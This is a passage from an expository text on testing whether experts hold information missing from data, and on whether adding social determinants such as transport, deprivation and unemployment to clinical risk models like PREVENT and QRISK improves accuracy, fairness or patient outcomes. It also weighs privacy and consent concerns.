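ExpertTest assumes that an expert's decision does not affect the outcome, which is only roughly true of the bleeding study. If a physician wrongly discharged a patient who then went to a hospital outside the network, the discharge would look correct in the data. Such missed outcomes alone are unlikely to explain why physicians were right in 42 of 44 pairs. If the physicians had no side information, the hospitals would have had to miss more than nine in ten bad outcomes among discharged patients to produce that result, and these hospitals belonged to the region's dominant network. It is harder to rule out that specialists treated some admitted patients whose bleeding would have stopped at home. The specialists made their own decisions, which reduces this risk, but they mostly saw patients whom the emergency physicians had admitted.

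The problem is much greater when the expert's job is to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisors at Georgia State University who help students stay on track. Advisors may help students whose problems the records don't show. Even with help, those students may get lower grades than others with similar records, so good advice can look harmful.

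Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it improves a student's outcome, an advisor chose it because of facts outside the data, and it helps more because of those facts. They prove that data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone are not enough to show that an action was expertly targeted, because different combinations of causes can produce identical data.

Schechtman and colleagues still used an adapted ExpertTest to look for signs of such targeting, with 424 students and 20 types of action. Five types were significantly linked to the student's grades that term or to staying enrolled. Three of the five were linked to lower grades: asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a course schedule, and warning about progress towards the degree. The five types made up 67% of the advisors' actions, and the researchers estimate that this share was potentially expertly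 targeted.

That figure is generous because it counts every use of the five actions, whatever the reason. The researchers also matched students mainly on what the university knew when they enrolled. An advisor who only reacted to last term's grades could therefore appear to have side information, even though an early-warning system could easily include those grades.

### What a negative result leaves open

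A negative result may only mean that the test used too few pairs. In Alur and colleagues' simulations, a test with 150 pairs had at least an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in about 60% of them. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right in about 75% for the same chance of detection.

Experts can also have the same gaps as the system. If the hospital's records omit transport and its doctors never ask about it, their judgements won't reflect it, and testing more pairs won't reveal the gap. The patients may well know, which is one reason to ask the people affected as well as the experts.

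### Finding out what the experts know

A positive result shows that experts have some useful information, but not what it is. In the bleeding study, it could be whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. It could also be the exact laboratory results, which the score rounds to a few levels. Alur and colleagues tested this second possibility by matching patients on the exact values. Among 1,000 close pairs, physicians were right in 36 of the 42 informative ones, so the exact values can't account for most of their advantage.

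An investigator can check any other candidate in the same way, by recording it, adding it to the inputs and matching again. If physicians who were right in 42 of 44 pairs are right in only about half once the pairs also match on blood thinners, blood thinners probably explain the result. The investigator should compare the share of pairs the physicians got right as well as the p-values, because matching on more inputs leaves fewer informative pairs, which alone may raise the p-value.

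The experts are the best source of candidates. An investigator can show a physician both records from an informative pair, without the outcomes, and ask why the decisions differed. Notes written at the time of the decisions are even better, because their writers did not yet know the outcomes.

Schechtman and colleagues read 1,594 of the advisors' comments. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the advisor looked for classes close together. Another had no permanent home. A third had been dropped from several courses for not paying and had no books.

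Some of the missing facts would be easy to record. Advisors' notes gave 166 reasons for asking a student to make an appointment, and 109 of them were low engagement, which usually meant the student had failed to book or attend one. A scheduling system could supply that information. The reasons for correcting a course schedule were more varied and included the student's workload, trouble with a particular course and the rules of a scholarship. A database could hold each of these, but an advisor also has to judge how they fit together. For example, one student wanted to put off a mathematics course because it needed special attention, and the advisor agreed. When another student wanted a break from mathematics, the advisor urged that student to take the course anyway.

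Students whose advisors recommended a schedule were more likely to stay enrolled, but the notes showed that many of them had asked for the advice. Someone who asks about next term's courses probably already plans to come back, so the result doesn't show that the advisors had targeted their help well.

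## Adding a missing category and measuring the effect

Once a hospital knows that lack of transport makes patients miss visits, it can start recording whether patients have transport and retrain its model. Researchers have often tried this with social determinants of health, such as income, housing and transport. Adding them has usually made predictions only slightly more accurate and has done little to reduce differences in errors between groups. Hardly anyone has checked whether patients ended up healthier.

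### Where the social facts come from

| Source | Cost | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the patient | Staff time at each visit | Usually the best, if people feel safe answering | Only people whom staff ask and who reply |
| Billing codes | Almost nothing, since staff enter codes anyway | Reflects what a clinician noticed | Poor |
| A program that reads doctors' notes | Computing, and people to check a sample by hand | Varies, so each hospital has to test it | Only what somebody wrote down |
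| The patient's address | Very little | Describes the area, not the household | Nearly everyone |

Asking patients about their social circumstances is slow, and Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* that most health systems lack the resources and incentives to do it widely. Clinics that do ask may still keep poor records. The study covers 17,857 primary care patients in Florida whose files included their own answers to such questions. Drug use was recorded as "unknown" for all of them, and smoking for 99%. The files also listed 99.9% as paying for their own care and 93% as having financial constraints, which is hard to believe for ordinary clinics.

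American billing codes include codes for problems such as homelessness, but Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* that large record systems do not code social facts reliably. A recorded code is decent evidence that a patient has the problem, but a missing code is very weak evidence that they don't.

Doctors' notes contain additional social facts, and Horsfall and colleagues report that language models have extracted them with some success. But a note that a patient's brother is homeless can still mislead a model. Suppose 5% of patients are homeless, and the model finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the other patients. Only 58% of the patients it flags would actually be homeless. A hospital therefore needs to know how often the model's flags are correct for its own patients.

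An address is easy to use, but it describes a neighbourhood rather than an individual patient. In the example of the hospital's phone calls, half of the patients with the same record have no transport. Suppose they live in two districts of equal size, where 70% and 30% of patients lack it. A model given the district but not each patient's access to transport would predict a 38% risk of a missed visit in the first district and 22% in the second. Adding the district removes 16% of the error caused by the missing transport data. Both predictions are still below the 40% threshold, so the hospital still phones nobody.

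Health systems can also use medical records to predict which patients have social problems. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, reviews a model from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, that predicted which patients would report food insecurity, financial distress or unstable housing. Its AUC was 0.68, which is good enough for deciding whom to ask first but too weak for recording its predictions as facts about patients.

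### Heart-risk equations

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate an adult's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors use such estimates to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. PREVENT leaves out race, which the older American equations included. An optional version adds a deprivation index for the patient's zip code, based on seven measures such as poverty, education and access to a vehicle.

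Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested the equations on 3.3 million people. The C-statistic, which is read like an AUC, was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men. Adding the deprivation index and two laboratory tests raised it by 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. The index alone probably added less.

The index might still have corrected errors for particular groups. In *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, Gauen, Petito and colleagues checked this among 161,202 people aged 30 to 39 who were members of a Californian health system. The table gives predicted risk divided by observed risk, so 1 means the two match.

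| Group | Without the index | With the index |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| White | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The equations predicted only about half of the cardiovascular disease that Black adults developed, and adding the index barely changed this. The figures for the other three groups moved slightly further from 1, though all the changes were well within the margin of error.

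The index probably could not help because it had nearly the same distribution in two groups with different rates of disease. In the study, about 38% of both Black and Hispanic adults lived in the three most deprived tenths of areas, but 1.4% of Black adults developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 0.6% of Hispanic adults. Gauen and colleagues suggest trying facts about individuals, such as income and access to care.

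Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, tested whether social factors improved the predictions of PREVENT, a cardiovascular risk equation, in 1,998 adults in Baltimore. After adjusting for PREVENT's estimate, people without work died of cardiovascular disease at 3.4 times the rate of people with work, while poverty, education and home ownership were no longer significantly associated with these deaths. Adding unemployment to the equation raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79, but the result was based on 53 deaths, and the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

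About half of the people without work gave disability or poor health as the reason, so unemployment may partly indicate illness that the equation does not include. Adding employment status could still improve predictions, but finding these people jobs would not necessarily lower their risk of heart disease.

Downie and colleagues mention that such small gains may occur because social conditions act largely through things the equations already include, such as blood pressure and smoking. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) retrained the equations with and without social facts in a much larger sample of 554,675 adults. They found only small changes, which differed in direction from group to group.

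A social fact can add little to a prediction and still matter for the decision that follows. Two patients may have the same 10% risk but need different help if only one can afford the prescription.

### Who gains or loses a statin recommendation

Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, calculated how switching to PREVENT would change statin eligibility at a medical centre in Nashville. Nearly all the PREVENT scores included the deprivation index. Of 36,430 patients not taking statins, 9,541 qualified for them under the older equations at the usual threshold of 7.5%, and 2,079 qualified under PREVENT. The number eligible fell by 78% overall and by 81% among Black patients.

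Some cardiologists propose lowering the threshold to make up for this. Compared with the old equations, a 3% threshold would increase recommendations by 33% for white patients but reduce them by 5% for Black patients. The size of a difference can depend heavily on the threshold.

The index narrowed the difference between Black patients and others, but only by lowering the scores of patients who were not Black. It did not identify more Black patients at risk. These results do not show that anyone would be worse off, since the older equations are known to overestimate risk. The results describe modelled recommendations, and nobody followed the patients to see who had a heart attack.

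### QRISK and old deprivation data

Britain's QRISK calculator has included area deprivation since its first version in 2007, and it added ethnicity a year later. Scotland's calculator, ASSIGN, also uses deprivation. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* argues that leaving deprivation out could widen inequalities, because poorer people have more heart disease.

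A calculator can include the right category but assign people to it wrongly because its data are old. Horsfall and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of QRISK relies on a deprivation measure last updated in 2011. If developers have rebuilt a poor district since then, its wealthier new residents still get the district's old score. A former resident who moved to a cheaper area gets that area's 2011 score, even if the area has since become poorer.

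QRISK's developers do report accuracy separately for each ethnic group. The results differ clearly, and adding nine more clinical variables hardly reduced the differences.

### Hospital admissions and heart failure

The individualized polysocial risk score combines many social facts into one estimate of a person's chance of needing hospital care within a year. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk*, developed it for people with type 2 diabetes. According to Razzano, the C-statistic was 0.71 among 10,192 patients, and 28% of patients with the top 5% of scores were hospitalized, about 13 times the rate in the lowest tenth. Facts about individuals predicted admission better than facts about areas. Housing was an especially strong predictor, although housing data were missing for 58% of patients.

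When Gou and colleagues applied the score to the general patients in Florida, its AUC was about 0.40, worse than guessing. The original score used personal facts from doctors' notes, while the new data came mostly from structured fields, so the same label may have meant different things in the two datasets. Retraining on local patients raised the AUC to 0.671. But age was the strongest predictor, and Gou and colleagues report no comparison with a model that had only age, sex and race, so it is unclear how much the social facts contributed.

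The claim that this version is fair is also misleading. In the comparison between groups, the model missed between 98.9% and 99.9% of the patients who later went into hospital, whatever their age, sex or ethnicity. The error rates are nearly equal because it identified almost none of these patients. At the cut-off the researchers finally chose, the score flagged 671 of 5,355 people, including about 71 who went into hospital, a third of all those who did. The comparison evidently used a different cut-off, so it does not show whether the score is fair at the chosen one.

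*Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without social data. The models predicted which of 6,207 patients would return to hospital with heart failure or die within six months. The two columns of results are for the two main types of heart failure, one in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat and one in which that share is reduced.

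| Inputs | C-statistic, normal share | C-statistic, reduced share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data only | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| With personal social facts from notes | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| With county data as well | 0.603 | 0.641 |

Personal facts lowered accuracy for the first type and raised it for the second, while county data did the opposite. This inconsistency is what one would expect from chance. The test set for the first type had only about 283 patients, so each of its C-statistics has a margin of error of about 0.07. Yeh and colleagues did not calculate a margin of error for the differences and advised caution in interpreting them.

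Weaknesses in the social data could also have hidden a real benefit. The researchers had no figures on how accurately their program read the notes. The county data consisted of 968 variables from 2019, with the same values for everyone in a county.

Financial constraint was still among the most influential inputs for both types. The gains may have been small because other inputs carry similar information.

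### Which benefits researchers measured

| Addition | Accuracy | Fairness between groups | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation in PREVENT | Up by 0.004 to 0.005, together with two laboratory tests | No improvement in young adults | Not measured |
| Unemployment in PREVENT | Up by about 0.03, not significant | Gains not significant for Black or white adults | Not measured |
| Social facts in the adapted polysocial score | No comparison without them | Equal only because the model missed nearly everyone | Not measured |
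| Social data in heart-failure models | Up by 0.017 and 0.004, with no margin of error | Improved by separate corrections | Not measured |

The corrections in the heart-failure study were statistical methods for evening out errors. One of them lowered the rate of missed cases among Hispanic patients from 1.22 to 0.99 times the rate among white patients. The paper does not attribute this change to the social data, and the corrections reduced accuracy somewhat.

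The last column is empty for most studies in the field. Razzano found 17 American studies that used AI to identify social risks among people on low incomes. Only one had evaluated help for the people it identified, in the form of a financial assistance programme for cancer patients. Some of the others found that social data improved predictions. One model estimated which of 14.2 million people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, would complete recommended care. Social data may be more useful for this prediction because completing care depends directly on whether people can get to it.

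### Missing data as information about access to care

An empty field can mean that nobody asked, that the patient refused to answer, or that the patient never came. In a study of children with asthma included in Razzano's review, relevant records were missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of richer ones. The model's error rate, averaged over missed cases and false alarms, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the rest.

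Suppose 30% of the children in each group have had a serious attack, and an attack appears in a child's file only if the child has the relevant records. Attacks would then appear in the files of 18% of poorer children and 23% of richer ones. A model that treats an empty field as "no attack" would rate the poorer children as healthier.

Statisticians often fill such gaps with estimates from similar patients. This works if the recorded facts explain why some values are missing. In *Moving beyond the empty cell*, El Mir, Bezerra de Sousa and colleagues (2026) argue that in health care the recorded facts rarely explain this, and that the real gap is the context in which staff recorded the data. For example, a night nurse may let a patient sleep because measuring blood sugar would also require finding an interpreter. Among nearly 25,000 intensive-care patients in one dataset, staff measured blood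 sugar 8% more often in English speakers than in others, so the number of tests reflects language as well as illness.

Other people drop out of the data. Indigenous Australians leave intensive care against medical advice almost four times as often as other patients, and the hospital's records stop when they leave. Patients who leave this way have nearly 50% higher mortality over the next eight years, so a model without their later records will underestimate their risk.

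Excluding people with incomplete records can make this worse. In Baltimore, the 1,496 people excluded for missing data were somewhat poorer than those who stayed in the study, and 3.5% of them died of cardiovascular disease within ten years, compared with 2.8% of those who stayed in. In the Californian study, about three-quarters of otherwise suitable adults under 40 lacked complete, usable data, so the equations' accuracy for them is unknown.

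El Mir and colleagues go too far if they mean that filling gaps is never good enough. In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice*, Hong (2026) reports that PREVENT still ranked patients well, with consistent results across subgroups, in a study that included 406,230 people with partly missing data. But that study concerned missing laboratory results and vital signs, and good average performance does not show that the method works for people who rarely see a doctor.

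A third option is to treat "unknown" as its own value, so that the model can learn from it. In Gou and colleagues' data, the field for food insecurity contained only two values, "nourished" and "unknown". The field was among the strongest predictors in their model even though it identified no one as hungry, so the model must have been using whether anyone had filled it in. Such a signal can vanish when a clinic changes its forms. It is safer to have separate values for "not asked", "declined to answer" and "asked, no problem", and to count each by group.

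### A before-and-after test

A team that adds a category can find out what it achieved in seven steps:

1. Write down the outcome, the decision and the threshold in advance. Check the outcome first, because extra inputs can make a model worse when its label is biased.
2. Train two versions of the model on the same patients, one with the new category and one without. If the team compares a new model with one from five years ago, fresh data may account for the improvement.
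3. Test both on the same patients, none of whom were in the training data.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy.
5. Repeat the comparison for each group, and give the number of people and outcomes in each.
6. Count the decisions that change, in both directions.
7. Use the new version at some clinics, chosen at random, and compare what happens to patients.

For the fourth step, the team can use the bootstrap. It draws a random sample from the test patients, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. It then calculates

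Δ = C(with the category) − C(without it)

and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Separate intervals for the two models are a poor substitute. Both models score the same patients, so a sample that happens to be difficult lowers both C-statistics and leaves the difference largely unaffected.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, show why the later steps are necessary. They studied a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. Its developers had replaced race with two clinical facts, earlier infections and how long the fever had lasted. The new version was fairer in one respect, because it detected infections in Black children and other children at more similar rates.

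The calculator's recommendations also changed. It advises doctors when to take a urine sample with a catheter, which is uncomfortable for the child. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained this recommendation and 7 lost it. Of 180 other children, 8 gained it and 35 lost it. About a quarter of the children therefore got different advice, but a team that looked only at the total number of recommendations would have missed this because the total hardly changed.

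The researchers then estimated the consequences with a decision tree, which weights each possible result by how likely it is and how harmful it would be. The average value of the decisions stayed almost the same, at 0.950 on their scale. The difference between the groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007. Anderson and colleagues call this change insignificant, with a p-value of 0.44, but it is three times the standard deviation they give, which would normally make it significant. The average result is clearer than the result on fairness. Both come from a model of what would happen to the children, so neither can replace the seventh step.

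The hospital's phone calls show that the three kinds of benefit do not always occur together. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same record, and half of them have no transport. Without transport data, the model cannot rank the patients, so its AUC is 0.5. With the data, the AUC is 0.74, and the hospital phones the 500 patients without transport, 250 of whom would otherwise miss their visit. If the caller can book a taxi and this prevents 40% of those missed visits, 100 more patients see a doctor. If the caller can only remind patients of the date, the number may be close to zero, even though the gain in accuracy is the same.

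### The case against recording

Improving a model does not always justify recording more information about people. A patient may tell a doctor about an eviction in confidence. If a program turns the doctor's note into a searchable field, many more people can find out about the eviction, including some the patient would never have told. Parents might fear that a record of homelessness will reach child protection services. If patients stop mentioning such things, the doctor loses information that the old system at least kept in the notes.

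Someone could also use the data to refuse a service. A hospital that records poverty to offer help might later use that record to avoid patients who are expensive to treat. Even a well-meant change to a medical category can deprive people of treatment. Horsfall and colleagues describe one such change, the removal of race from lung function equations. Under the new equations, the same breath test result indicates worse lung function for a Black patient. This can lead to an earlier diagnosis, but it can also make an operation look too risky. In a study with hypothetical cases, the change reduced the share of Black patients whom surgeons would refer for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

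The Baltimore study classified people by whether they had worked in the previous month, then followed them for ten years. That is reasonable for research, but a patient who found a job soon afterwards could still be labelled "unemployed" in a medical file years later. A yes-or-no field also treats someone who retired early the same as someone who cannot find work.

Finally, a prediction may not lead to any help. Of the 671 people whom the polysocial score flagged in the test, about 600 did not go into hospital during the year. If a social worker phones them all, some will get useful support anyway. If there is no social worker, staff learn from the flag only that these people are poor and at risk.

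El Mir and colleagues conclude that developers should ask whether a model ought to exist before they ask how well it performs. This is a sensible first question for a system that helps no one. The conclusion is less convincing as an argument against ever recording people's categories, because missing data can also harm people. Where the law forbids collecting data on ethnicity, as Horsfall and colleagues say it often does in France, nobody can check whether a medical score works equally well for every ethnic group.

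### Consent, limits on use and acting without a record

One response is to ask for consent and let people refuse without losing care. This is necessary but weak, since a patient who depends on a hospital may not feel free to refuse. Refusals also create new gaps in the data. Communities can instead hold some of the control. El Mir and colleagues point to Indigenous data sovereignty, under which a community decides what others may collect about it and for what purpose. They argue that this makes records more complete because it addresses people's reasons for staying out of them.

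Limits on use can deal with some of the remaining risks. A hospital can store social facts separately from the main file, show them only to staff who arrange help, and forbid their use in billing or in decisions to turn patients away. It can also have each fact expire after six months, so that someone has to ask again. But a later owner or government could drop these rules, and stored data can leak. The hospital avoids these risks only if it never collects the data.

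Sometimes the hospital can help patients without recording whether they have transport. For example, it could offer a free ride to everyone who books a visit. If only the 500 patients without transport accept, the rides cost the same as if the hospital had predicted perfectly who needed one. Some car owners will accept too, so this works best when help is cheap or when people have little reason to take what they don't need. It would not work for a programme with 50 places and 500 people who want one, because somebody has to choose among them.

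The hospital could test whether the offer works by starting it at randomly chosen clinics and comparing missed visits with those at the other clinics. An anonymous survey of a few hundred patients could then show whether people without transport had benefited, without adding a permanent entry to anyone's file.
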